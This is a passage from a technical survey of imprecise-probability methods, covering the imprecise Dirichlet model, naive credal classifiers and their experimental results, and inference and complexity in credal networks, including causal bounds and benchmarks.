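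The width also leaves out sampling error. For the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval for s = 2 is [0.499, 0.501], while the 95% confidence interval is [0.47, 0.53]. If many people each tossed a fair coin 1,000 times, only about 8% of their intervals for s = 2 would contain 1/2. The width measures how much the prediction depends on how the virtual observations are split among the classes. This dependence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. As a result, the decision rules can choose a class when its lead is very small. Maximality prefers one class to another as soon as its count is ahead by more than s, so with s = 2 it chooses heads after 502 heads and 498 tails.

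The usual defence is that the model produces a set of complete posterior distributions, and the two predictive bounds describe only their averages. For this coin, each posterior's 95% range is about as wide as the confidence interval. The model can also give much wider intervals for other questions than for the next draw. In Bernard's example, an event has not occurred in 100 trials, and the question is whether its true probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. With s = 1, the posterior probability that it does ranges from 0 to 0.905. This is a good defence of the model, but not of a classifier that keeps only the two predictive bounds. By contrast, a relative-likelihood set needs no prior and shrinks at the same rate as sampling error. It contains every distribution that gives the data at least a chosen fraction of the highest achievable probability.

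### When an observation may be wrong

The most serious objection to the model is that possible mistakes in the data can keep its intervals from narrowing. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) add a known probability that the observer misreads a marble's colour. They prove that if every colour can be mistaken for every other, the probability interval for the next marble's true colour stays at [0, 1] for any number of draws and any error rate above zero.

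Their smallest example has two colours, s = 2 and two draws, both read as red. If the observer never makes mistakes, the interval for red is [0.5, 1]. If 1% of readings are wrong, a prior that gives red only a millionth of the virtual observations puts the probability of red on the next draw at only about 0.002, because two misreadings from a bag with almost no red marbles are a far better explanation than two real red marbles. More extreme priors bring this probability arbitrarily close to 0. More draws don't help, because for any number of draws the set contains a prior under which they are all better explained as mistakes.

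Only a tiny part of the set of priors causes the problem. Another of their examples has 12 readings of the first colour, 23 of the second and a 20% error rate. The upper probability of the first colour is 1, but it would be about 0.34 without the priors that give that colour more than 99.999% of the virtual observations. Excluding extreme priors is therefore an effective remedy. In the example with two red readings and a 1% error rate, requiring each colour to have at least 1% of the virtual observations raises the lower probability of red from 0 to 0.48.

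But then the interval before any draws is [0.01, 0.99] instead of [0, 1], and a minimum share for each colour makes the bounds depend on the list of colours again. In 2009 Piatti and colleagues extended the result to near-ignorance priors in general, and suggested starting from stronger assumptions even if that means giving up the symmetry and embedding principles. It is hard to avoid following their advice in machine learning, because training labels often contain mistakes. Applying Walley's formulas directly to such labels gives useful intervals only if you treat every label as correct.

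## Classifiers that return several classes when data are thin

The imprecise Dirichlet model gives probability intervals for the next draw from a bag, but a classifier has to combine evidence from many features. The naive credal classifier, which Marco Zaffalon introduced in 2001, does this by putting the model's set of priors into naive Bayes. It returns one class when every prior in the set leads to the same answer, and several classes otherwise.

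### Naive Bayes with a set of priors

Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. The probability of class c for an input with feature values a₁, …, a_k is then proportional to

P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × … × P(a_k | c)

Each factor comes from a table of counts. Suppose the training data are ten mushrooms:

| | Edible | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| All mushrooms | 6 | 4 |
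| Red cap | 2 | 1 |
| White gills | 2 | 1 |

A new mushroom has a red cap and white gills. With plain frequencies, "edible" scores 6/10 × 2/6 × 2/6 = 0.067 and "poisonous" scores 4/10 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.025, so naive Bayes classifies the mushroom as edible, with a probability of 0.73. With the uniform prior, the probability is 0.64 and the mushroom is still classified as edible.

The naive credal classifier adds s virtual mushrooms and allows every way of dividing them among the classes and feature values. With s = 1, if the virtual mushroom is poisonous and has a red cap and white gills, the scores become 6/11 × 2/6 × 2/6 = 0.061 for edible and 5/11 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.073 for poisonous, so the probability of "edible" is 0.45. If it is edible and has the same features, that probability rises to 0.84. These are the lowest and highest values across all the priors, so one virtual mushroom can change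 which class is more probable.

The classifier chooses its output by maximality. For each ordered pair of classes c′ and c″, it finds the smallest ratio of the probability of c′ to that of c″ over all priors. If that minimum is above 1, c′ dominates c″ and the classifier drops c″. For the new mushroom, the ratio of edible to poisonous can fall to 0.83, and the ratio of poisonous to edible can fall to 0.19. Neither class dominates the other, so the classifier returns both.

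Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, reduce the search over priors to a single number x, the number of virtual observations that belong to c″. The smallest ratio of c′ to c″ is the minimum, for x between 0 and s, of

[(n(c″) + x) / (n(c′) + s − x)]^(k − 1) × the product over all features j of n(a_j, c′) / (n(a_j, c″) + x)

Here n(c) is the number of training examples in class c, and n(a_j, c) is the number of those with the new input's value of feature j. For the mushroom, x = 1 gives 5/6 × (2 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 0.83. The minimum isn't always at x = s, because virtual edible mushrooms with brown caps also make a red-capped mushroom less likely to be edible. The function is convex when all the counts for c′ are above zero, so a standard numerical search finds the minimum quickly. If one of those counts is zero, the ratio can fall to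 0, and c′ can't dominate any class.

Inputs like this mushroom, whose most probable class changes with the prior, are called prior-dependent. They become rarer as data accumulate. With 100 mushrooms in the same proportions, the probability of "edible" ranges only from 0.69 to 0.74, so the classifier returns "edible" alone.

*Multi-label Chaining with Imprecise Probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2021) uses a simpler version that fixes the class probabilities at their estimated values and uses a separate count-based interval for each feature. For the ten mushrooms, this gives a range of 0.43 to 0.87, which is slightly wider because the virtual observations in different tables no longer have to be consistent with each other.

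### When values are missing for a reason

Naive Bayes usually skips missing values. This is harmless if the values are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value. Survey answers about income often break this condition, since people with very high incomes may be more likely to leave the question blank. The recorded answers are then biased, and more data with the same kind of gaps will not correct the bias. It is usually impossible to tell from the incomplete data whether values are missing at random.

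Corani and Zaffalon's naive credal classifier 2 handles data with gaps that may not be random. The user lists the features whose gaps are random, and the list may differ between the training data and the inputs to classify. For every other feature, the dominance test covers all possible ways of filling the gaps as well as all priors. The original classifier already did this for gaps in the training data, but it assumed that gaps in a new input were random.

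Suppose cap colour is missing for 15 of 60 edible mushrooms and 16 of 40 poisonous ones. Among the rest, 15 of the 45 edible and 6 of the 24 poisonous mushrooms have red caps. These are the same proportions as before, so if a third of the edible and a quarter of the poisonous mushrooms again have white gills, naive Bayes still gives "edible" a probability of 0.73. But the true number of red caps could be anywhere from 15 to 30 among the edible mushrooms and from 6 to 22 among the poisonous ones. The worst case for "edible" is 15 and 22. With those counts and the worst prior, its probability falls to 0.45, so the credal classifier returns both classes.

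Missing values in the training data add almost no computation, because the worst case uses the lowest possible count for one class and the highest for the other. Missing values in the new input are harder to handle, since trying every combination of values takes exponential time. Corani and Zaffalon give an exact method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of features and, at worst, with the square of the number of values per feature. Training time grows linearly with the number of features.

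They also constructed an example in which ordinary testing fails. The data are the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with three votes as features and the party as the class. They erased two of the votes for one common type of member from one party in the training data, and the same two votes for a common type from the other party in the test data. Each deletion affected about 26% of the records.

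Naive Bayes reached 88.2% accuracy in cross-validation on the training data but only 71.4% on the test data. The conservative classifier returned a single party for 55.3% of the test records and was right on 99.2% of them. On the rest, naive Bayes was right only 37.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When Corani and Zaffalon declared all missing values random, the credal classifier always returned one party and matched naive Bayes exactly, so a set of priors alone did not help. Because the deletions were malicious, the example shows that such failures can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

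### Results on 18 data sets

For their main experiments, Corani and Zaffalon took 18 complete data sets from a public repository, used half of each for training and half for testing, and deleted values artificially. In one setting, the deletions depended on the values and followed a different pattern in training and testing. They then ran the credal classifier twice, once with all gaps declared random, so that only the prior could cause indecision, and once with no such assumption. Naive Bayes had an overall accuracy of 80.9%. The averages, with s = 1, were as follows:

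| | Gaps declared random | No assumption about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with several classes returned | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Average size of those sets | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Those sets that contain the true class | 84.3% | 96.6% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy where the credal classifier returned one class | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy where it returned several | 48.0% | 71.3% |

The set sizes and the share of sets containing the true class are for data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average.

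When missing values were declared random, the classifier returned several classes for a small group of inputs, and naive Bayes was wrong on most of them. In every data set and under every kind of deletion, naive Bayes was less accurate on such inputs than on the others. In another setting, with 5% of all values deleted at random, the sets returned for the letter-recognition data averaged 2.7 of the 26 letters and contained the right one 58% of the time, whereas naive Bayes was right on only 22% of the same inputs.

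The version without assumptions is much less useful. On a data set of chess endgames with random deletions, it returned one class for only 5.4% of inputs, although naive Bayes classified 86.1% of the remaining inputs correctly. Corani and Zaffalon admit that it can be too cautious. When they raised the deletion rate from 5% to 15% on a data set with 40 features, the share of inputs given one class fell from 54.3% to 1.2%. Reducing the data to 14 features raised the share to 10.2%, and declaring half of those features random raised it to 58.5%.

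Partial knowledge of a missing value can also help. In data on eucalyptus trees, the conservative classifier returned all five classes for 35 inputs that lacked a value for the trees' vigour. For every class, at least one level of vigour never occurred with that class in the training data. A class with a zero count cannot dominate another, so the classifier could not rule out any class when the missing value could be any level. When Corani and Zaffalon restricted the missing value to five of the seven levels, the classifier returned only the correct class for 32 of the 35 inputs.

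### Relatives of the naive credal classifier

Later classifiers mostly change one part of this design. Some drop the assumption that features are independent. In a tree-augmented network, each feature may depend on one other feature as well as on the class, so white gills could be common among red-capped poisonous mushrooms and rare among other poisonous mushrooms. This is more realistic, but it splits the data into smaller groups. The ten-mushroom table has only one red-capped poisonous mushroom, so with s = 1 the interval for the probability of each gill colour in that group would be 0.5 wide.

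Credal decision trees, which Abellán and Moral described in 2005, apply the intervals to a tree of questions. An ordinary tree chooses questions that lower the entropy of the classes, a measure of how mixed a group is. A credal tree instead uses the highest entropy that any distribution in the credal set allows. A group of three edible mushrooms has an ordinary entropy of zero, but with s = 1 its upper entropy is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for a group of 30. Splitting the data into tiny groups that happen to be pure therefore lowers the upper entropy less than the ordinary entropy. Random forests combine many trees. Shaker and Hüllermeier published a credal version in 2021, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) lists among the models that predict convex sets of distributions.

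Credal model averaging applies the set of priors to the choice of model instead of to the counts. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by that model's posterior probability. Corani and Zaffalon replaced the single prior over a collection of naive Bayes models with a set of priors. Corani and Antonucci did the same for AODE, an ensemble with one network per feature, in which all the other features depend on that feature and on the class. They let the prior probability of each network vary but kept it at 1% or more, because a classifier that starts from all possible priors never learns.

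They compared two ways of weighting the networks on 40 data sets:

| | Bayesian weights | Compression weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with one class returned | 94% | 99% |
| Sets that contain the true class | 90% | 95% |
| Average size of those sets | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Single-prior accuracy on inputs with one class returned | 83% | 82% |
| Single-prior accuracy on prior-dependent inputs | 52% | 47% |

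With Bayesian weights, one network often gets nearly all the weight, because the likelihoods of different networks can differ by several orders of magnitude. Compression weights use the logarithms of these likelihoods, which spreads the weight more evenly and makes it less sensitive to the prior. This reduced the share of prior-dependent inputs from 6% to 1%, which shows that prior-dependence is affected by how the classifier combines the networks as well as by the input.

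This also limits how much the credal version can improve the score. Using a set of priors raised the Bayesian-weighted ensemble's score by about 1% under u65 and 2% under u80, and the compression-weighted ensemble's score by generally less than 1% under either measure. The compression-weighted credal ensemble scored significantly higher than the naive credal classifier. It also had a better average rank than credal model averaging and credal decision trees, but none of those differences was significant at the 95% level.

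### Would a threshold do as well?

An obvious objection to these results is that naive Bayes is a weak baseline. Its probabilities are often far too extreme because it counts related features as separate evidence. Suppose a red cap is 4/3 times as common among edible mushrooms as among poisonous ones, and the data list cap colour ten times under different names. Naive Bayes then multiplies the odds that a red-capped mushroom is edible by (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, instead of by 4/3. The naive credal classifier makes the same mistake. Its set of priors represents uncertainty in the probabilities estimated from the counts, not in the independence assumption, so with enough data its interval narrows around the same wrong value.

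A fairer comparison is with a Bayesian classifier that has a reject option and a threshold chosen on separate data. The threshold works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate.

Corani and Zaffalon answer part of the objection with experiments. They point out that if the credal interval had the same width for every input, a higher threshold for naive Bayes could reproduce the credal classifier's behaviour. In practice the width varies, because the training data contain more examples similar to some inputs than to others. With 67 heart scans for training, the credal classifier returned both classes whenever naive Bayes gave its answer a probability below 75%, and on those inputs naive Bayes was no better than random guessing. With 1,300 e-mails for training in a spam data set, the credal classifier returned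 a single class for about 40% of the inputs on which naive Bayes gave its answer a probability of only 50–55%.

Across the 18 data sets, naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90% on 62% of the inputs. When missing values were declared missing at random, the credal classifier returned several classes for 1.5% of these confident cases. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of that group, compared with 94% of the other confident cases. A rule that abstained only when the probability fell below 90% would have accepted all of its answers in that group. But the group makes up only about 1% of all inputs, and Corani and Zaffalon did not test whether a tuned threshold would have had fewer errors overall at the same rate of abstention. Corani and Antonucci also left the comparison with the reject option to future work.

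In 2022, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke compared a credal classifier with naive Bayes on data in which each input has several yes-or-no labels. The credal classifier skipped a label when its probability interval contained 1/2, and naive Bayes skipped it when the probability was within a fixed distance of 1/2. When 40% or more of the training labels were missing or randomly replaced, the credal classifier's error rate on the labels it predicted fell faster than that of naive Bayes. Even at its strictest threshold, where it skipped every label with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, naive Bayes still made predictions on many of the hard cases. When the researchers reversed training labels instead, the two methods behaved similarly.

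When trained on only 10% of the data, the credal classifier skipped many labels. As the training set grew, its error rate approached that of ordinary naive Bayes. The threshold methods did not adapt in this way. A credal sum-product network, which is a more complex probabilistic model, often gave results close to those of the threshold methods.

These experiments are good evidence that credal abstention, unlike a fixed threshold, responds to a lack of data, but weaker evidence that it chooses the right labels to skip. The researchers did not tune the thresholds separately for each training set. They also compared error rates without holding the number of skipped labels equal, and a method can always lower its error rate by skipping more labels. In the 2021 experiments, with 40% of the labels missing from a music data set and s = 5.5, more than 65% of the partial answers were consistent with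 all the true labels, but those answers covered less than half of the labels.

### From a set of classes to a robustness score

All these experiments used small tables of discrete data, and their results are now of historical interest. The method is still in use, and recent work has turned it into a score that researchers can compare directly with a probability threshold. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) start with an ordinary naive Bayes classifier and enlarge a credal set around its distribution until some distribution in the set predicts another class. The size of the set at that point is the robustness of the prediction.

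One way to grow the set is to mix each probability table with any other possible table, giving the other table weight ε. For the red-capped mushroom, with plain frequencies, "edible" remains the only class returned until ε reaches about 0.10. For each ε, the test uses the lowest feature probabilities for the predicted class and the highest for its rival, as in the naive credal classifier. Maximality and E-admissibility return a single class in exactly the same cases, so either rule can define the set of classes here.

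Robustness is the same for 10 mushrooms as for 100 with the same proportions. It measures how much error a prediction could withstand, whereas the count-based intervals estimate how much doubt the lack of data creates. Detavernier and De Bock compared robustness with five uncertainty scores, including the highest class probability, which the reject option uses, and the disagreement among ten classifiers trained on resampled data. With small training sets or a shift between the training and test data, the uncertainty scores became less reliable, but robustness continued to work well even though it ignores the amount of data. It also worked well with plenty of data and no shift.

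*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the method to generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, and to other ways of growing the set. On benchmark data, predictions with higher robustness were again more often correct, and the new scores were competitive with the uncertainty scores. This is a more modest result than the 2025 advantage on small and shifted data. Naive Bayes and generative forests are also still much simpler than the neural networks that most people would now want to check.

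## Credal networks: graphical models with bounded probabilities

The naive credal classifier uses one fixed graph, in which the class influences every feature directly. A credal network can have any graph without cycles, so it can also model chains of causes and support queries about any of its variables.

The ordinary version is a Bayesian network, which consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of all other variables except its descendants. The probability of a complete set of values is therefore a product with one factor from each table:

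P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_n | parents of x_n)

A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each distribution in its tables with a credal set. For a yes-or-no variable, this local credal set is an interval of probabilities.

### A network with two variables

Let A mean that a machine part is faulty and B that a quick test flags it, with an arrow from A to B. The factory knows only that between 20% and 40% of parts are faulty, and that the test flags 70% to 90% of faulty parts and 10% to 20% of sound ones. Any choice of three numbers from these intervals gives an ordinary Bayesian network, in which

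P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

The lowest and highest values come from these choices:

| Bound | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest P(B) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Highest P(B) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Lowest P(A given B) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Highest P(A given B) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

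The test flags between 22% and 48% of parts, and a flagged part is faulty with a probability between about 0.47 and 0.86. False alarms make a flag more common but less informative, so P(B) is lowest when there are few of them and P(A | B) is lowest when there are many. Each question therefore needs its own search. P(A and B) is between 0.14 and 0.36, but dividing that interval by the one for P(B) doesn't give the correct bounds on P(A | B). It gives a range from 0.29 to more than 1, because it mixes numbers from different networks.

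All four bounds use endpoints of the local intervals. If two of the three numbers stay fixed, the result only rises or only falls as the third increases, so its extreme values are at the endpoints. The tutorial slides *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) give the general theorem. When every local credal set is closed, convex and free to vary separately from the others, each bound is reached by some choice of one corner from each set.

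### Rows that vary together

This example lets the two rows of the test's table vary separately, so 0.7 can go with either 0.1 or 0.2, but the rows may be linked. Suppose a single threshold controls the test. A strict setting flags 70% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, a lenient setting flags 90% and 20%, and settings in between lie on the straight line between these pairs. The combination of 0.7 and 0.2 is then impossible, and P(A | B) is between 0.53 and 0.82. The bounds on P(B) stay the same because they occur at the strict and lenient settings.

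da Rocha and Cozman (2013), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, a paper first presented in 2002, distinguish these two kinds of table. They favour separate specification because people find it easier to state their beliefs one row at a time, and because it adds no further constraints. But some knowledge does link the rows. The statement that smoking makes lung cancer more likely, for example, requires the probability for smokers to be at least as high as the one for non-smokers, whatever the two values are. Treating linked rows as separate gives bounds that are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

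### Two meanings of independence

With sets of distributions, "independent" can mean two things, and the graph alone doesn't determine which. The usual choice leads to the strong extension. It contains every joint distribution obtained by choosing one distribution from each local credal set and multiplying them as in a Bayesian network, along with all weighted averages of these joint distributions.

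The alternative is epistemic irrelevance. It requires only that, once the parents' values are known, learning about other non-descendants leaves the *set* of plausible distributions for a variable unchanged. Individual distributions in the joint set may still contain some dependence. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, uses two coins to show the difference. Each coin has a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, and no arrow connects them. One possible joint distribution is

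| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| First coin tails | 3/8 | 1/8 |

If one coin lands heads, the other lands heads with probability 1/4, and if it lands tails, that probability is 3/4. Both numbers are within the permitted interval, so this distribution satisfies epistemic irrelevance in both directions. It isn't in the strong extension, because the coins depend on each other. The probability that the two coins match is between 3/8 and 5/8 under the strong extension, and between 1/4 and 3/4 under epistemic irrelevance. In general, the joint set under epistemic irrelevance contains the strong extension, so its bounds are at least as wide.

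The strong extension is the natural choice when a single Bayesian network is correct and only its probabilities are uncertain, as with two coins of unknown bias tossed separately. Epistemic irrelevance is better when independence is only an approximation. For instance, somebody might choose the second coin after seeing the first result, and we know only that any coin they choose has a bias within the interval.

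Epistemic irrelevance is also asymmetric. In a chain from smoking to lung cancer to a test result, it makes smoking irrelevant to the test once we know whether the patient has cancer, but it does not make the test irrelevant to smoking. In an ordinary Bayesian network, reversing both arrows leaves the independence assumptions unchanged. De Bock considers this asymmetry an advantage because people who draw such graphs usually care about the direction of the arrows.

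### Computing the bounds

An approximate method can return an interval that is too narrow or too wide. Inner bounds lie inside the exact interval and so overstate the model's certainty, while outer bounds contain the exact interval, which makes them safe but possibly uninformative.

The simplest exact method for the strong extension checks every combination of corners. The two-variable network has eight combinations, but the number grows quickly. da Rocha and Cozman give an example with four variables, one of which is the child of the other three. If every variable has three values and every local credal set has three corners, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion.

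Much of this work is unnecessary. If a variable without children has been observed, only the corners of its local sets that give the observed value its lowest or highest probability matter. In an example with three variables, this reduces the number of combinations from 48.8 million to 12,800. Da Rocha and Cozman also remove variables from the calculation one at a time, discarding points that are not corners of the intermediate sets. On an 18-variable network about whether a car will start, their program found the exact bound by examining 3,490 points instead of more than a billion.

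The 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998, avoids enumeration. It requires every variable to have two values and the graph to be a polytree, meaning that there is at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each variable passes an interval to its neighbours. To bound the probability of a child of B in the factory example, we need only the interval [0.22, 0.48] and the child's table, not the eight combinations behind the interval. Observed variables pass similar intervals in the other direction. The result is exact because two numbers fully describe a credal set for a variable with two values. With three values, the set is a polygon, and the number of corners can grow with every step.

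*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (Cozman, de Campos and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2004) adapts 2U to graphs with loops. One version passes intervals around the loops until they converge. It was quick and fairly accurate on two test networks, with a mean square error of 1.3%, but its results are not guaranteed to be inner or outer bounds. Another version cuts the loops in several ways, computes an interval for each and intersects the intervals. This gives outer bounds, with errors of 5% and 7.2% on the same networks.

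A third approach turns the problem into a query about an ordinary Bayesian network. It adds a selector variable for each local credal set, with one value for each corner of the set. The factory example has three selectors with two values each. If all their values are equally likely beforehand, the setting that is most probable given B is also the one that makes B most probable. That setting selects 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, which give the upper bound of 0.48. Finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest is a standard problem called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) query, so existing software can solve it. The bound is exact if the solver is exact, but a heuristic search gives an inner bound.

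For larger networks, the usual method is ApproxLP, which solves a sequence of linear programs. Each program optimizes one local distribution while holding the others fixed. To find the lowest P(A | B), it might start from the choices that give 0.86. Lowering P(A) to 0.2 gives 0.69, lowering P(B | A) to 0.7 gives 0.64, and raising P(B | not A) to 0.2 gives the exact bound, 0.47.

The sequence can also stop too early. Suppose two independent coins each have a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.9. The highest probability that they match is 0.82, when both have a probability of 0.9. But a search that starts with both at 0.3 stops at 0.58, because changing either coin alone makes a match less likely. Every step of ApproxLP uses a Bayesian network that the model permits, so its bounds are inner bounds. Restarting from random points helps but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the exact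 bounds.

### How hard the problem is

Computing a bound under the strong extension requires choosing a distribution from every local credal set and calculating a probability in the resulting Bayesian network. The calculation alone is hard on graphs with many loops. Cozman and colleagues proved that the combined problem is NP^PP-complete in general. For problems in this class, even checking a proposed solution can require solving a hard counting problem. MAP queries in Bayesian networks are in the same class.

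On polytrees, the calculation is easy once the distributions have been chosen, but choosing them is still hard. Da Rocha and Cozman prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. For each number, they create a variable that is either certainly zero or certainly equal to that number, and further variables add up the results. The upper probability that the total is 11 is 1 if a suitable subset exists, as it does here with 3 and 8, and 0 otherwise. Computing these bounds is therefore at least as hard as subset-sum, which makes it NP-hard, and no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

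That proof needs variables with many values. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, strengthened the result and compared the two kinds of independence:

| Graph | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
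| Any graph without cycles | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

In a tree, each variable has at most one parent. Under the strong extension, inference in trees is NP-hard even if no variable has more than three values, and Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) showed in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* that a single three-valued variable is enough to make inference NP-hard. If every variable has two values, the 2U algorithm performs inference in trees and other polytrees in polynomial time.

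Epistemic irrelevance makes inference in trees easier than the strong extension does, even though its joint set is larger. The strong extension requires the same table entry to apply whatever happens elsewhere in the network, so one choice affects many parts of the calculation. Epistemic irrelevance allows a different distribution from the local set in each situation, so an algorithm can find the worst case for each part separately and then combine the results.

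A hidden Markov model is a chain of unobserved states, each with its own observation. When predicting the last state from earlier observations, strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same bounds, so the fast algorithm for epistemic irrelevance also works for the strong extension. The bounds can differ for other queries. In a four-variable example, the lower probability of an earlier observation given a later one is 4/7 under the strong extension but 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance.

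The hardness results concern computing exact bounds in the worst case. Mauá and colleagues point out that, under the strong extension, an algorithm can approximate the bounds to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if the variables have a limited number of values and the graph is close enough to a tree.

### The CREPO benchmark

*CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) provides a benchmark of 378 randomly generated credal networks with their exact bounds. It can be used to measure how large the errors of approximate methods are in practice, which hardness proofs don't show. The networks have at most ten variables, with two or three values each, and between two and six corners per local credal set. For every network, the benchmark includes one question with observations and one without, both chosen so that as much of the graph as possible affects the answer.

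One study compared ApproxLP with a new method that removes variables one at a time but limits the number of corners in each intermediate set. Whenever a set has too many, the method replaces the two closest corners with their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the original set, so the method, like ApproxLP, gives inner bounds.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Speed relative to the exact method |
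|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times faster |
| At most 10 corners | 0.0011 | 87 times faster |
| At most 5 corners | 0.0045 | 147 times faster |

An average error of less than 0.01 is small for most purposes, and limiting the number of corners worked better than ApproxLP on both measures. But the benchmark only used networks small enough for the exact method, so it can't show whether the errors stay small on networks where people need an approximation. Both methods also err towards intervals that are too narrow, so they can't provide a worst-case guarantee.

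### Expert opinions and mixed evidence

Credal networks are useful when probabilities come from experts who disagree. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) gives the example of a US intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When asked what this meant, the people who wrote the report gave probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. A credal network can represent that whole interval, along with the report's reasoning about how a coup or an assassination might lead to an invasion. An average of 0.5 would hide how differently the experts understood the phrase they had agreed on.

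Intervals can also combine different kinds of evidence. Cozman and Mauá describe a network for assessing the danger of debris flows, destructive slides of mud and rock. It uses physical formulas for some variables, expert judgment for others, and counts for the rest. An expert might put the probability of a certain grain size between 0.1 and 0.2. For soil that absorbs water slowly, one interval from the counts is [0.0988, 0.1235], which the imprecise Dirichlet model gives for 8 cases out of 79 with s = 2. The researchers tested the network in simulations of a Swiss creek basin.

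### Questions that data can't settle

Causal questions produce intervals for a different reason, which is that even unlimited data may not determine the answer. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% without it. The average effect is exactly 0.2, but the trial does not determine what share of patients recover *because* of the treatment, meaning that they would recover with it but not without it.

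Some patients may recover either way, some in neither case, some only with the treatment and some only without it. In total, 60% would recover with the treatment and 40% would recover without it. The share who would recover only with the treatment can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Studying more patients would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

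A structural causal model describes such situations by making each observed variable a fixed function of its parents and a hidden variable, here the patient's group. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020), in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, show that the observed frequencies place linear constraints on the hidden variable's distribution. For a broad class of models, the distributions that satisfy these constraints form local credal sets, and the whole model becomes a credal network, so credal network algorithms can answer causal questions about it. The interval shrinks to a single number when the data and assumptions determine the answer. One of their examples keeps the frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 but assumes that the fourth group doesn't exist, which makes the third group exactly 20%.

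Their paper also revisits a well-known trial in which some participants didn't take the treatment they were assigned. Balke and Pearl had found that the effect was between −0.23 and −0.15. The credal network gave −0.23 to −0.21, which Zaffalon and colleagues present as exact. The wider interval appears to be correct. The reported frequencies imply that 5% to 6% of participants would avoid one of the two options whichever group they were assigned to, so the trial provides no evidence of how that option would affect them. Depending on how they would respond, the effect could be as high as −0.15 with the same observed frequencies.

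In 2020 tests on randomly generated causal models, the exact intervals had an average width of less than 0.1. With a limit of one minute, ApproxLP could handle up to 141 observed variables in trees, 92 in polytrees and 38 in graphs with loops. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) proves that causal inference of this kind is NP-hard even on polytrees. It proposes a method that samples Bayesian networks consistent with the data and reports the range of their answers. This again gives inner bounds, because the sample may miss the extremes.

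### Credal sum-product networks

Some models make credal inference easy by restricting the form of the calculation. A sum-product network computes probabilities with a graph of additions and multiplications, where each addition is a weighted average. A credal sum-product network lets these weights vary within a credal set. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) traces the idea to work from 2017 that enlarged the weights of an ordinary network into sets to test how robust its classifications were. Detavernier and De Bock's robustness scores for generative forests follow the same approach.

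In the factory example, the first addition averages over faulty and sound parts, with weights P(A) and P(not A). To find the lowest P(B), we first take the lowest value in each branch, 0.7 for faulty parts and 0.1 for sound ones. We then choose the weights that give the lowest average, 0.2 and 0.8, and get 0.22. Larger networks need only one such pass from bottom to top.

*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) converts credal networks into probabilistic circuits and computes a bound in a single pass through the circuit. The same row of a conditional probability table may appear in several places, and the pass can choose a different value each time. No single Bayesian network would allow this, so the result is an outer bound. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the circuit,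 which may be large. In experiments, the bound was often close to exact.

Their example is a fictional disease with three strains, of which only the third is severe. At most 10% of patients have the severe strain, and a rule treats patients when their test result and symptoms agree. Among patients with the severe strain, half test positive and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. The test is positive half the time whether or not these patients have symptoms, so the two disagree in exactly half of severe cases, wherever the symptom rate falls in its interval. The upper probability that a patient needs treatment and the rule denies it is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

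### Do the bounds become too wide?

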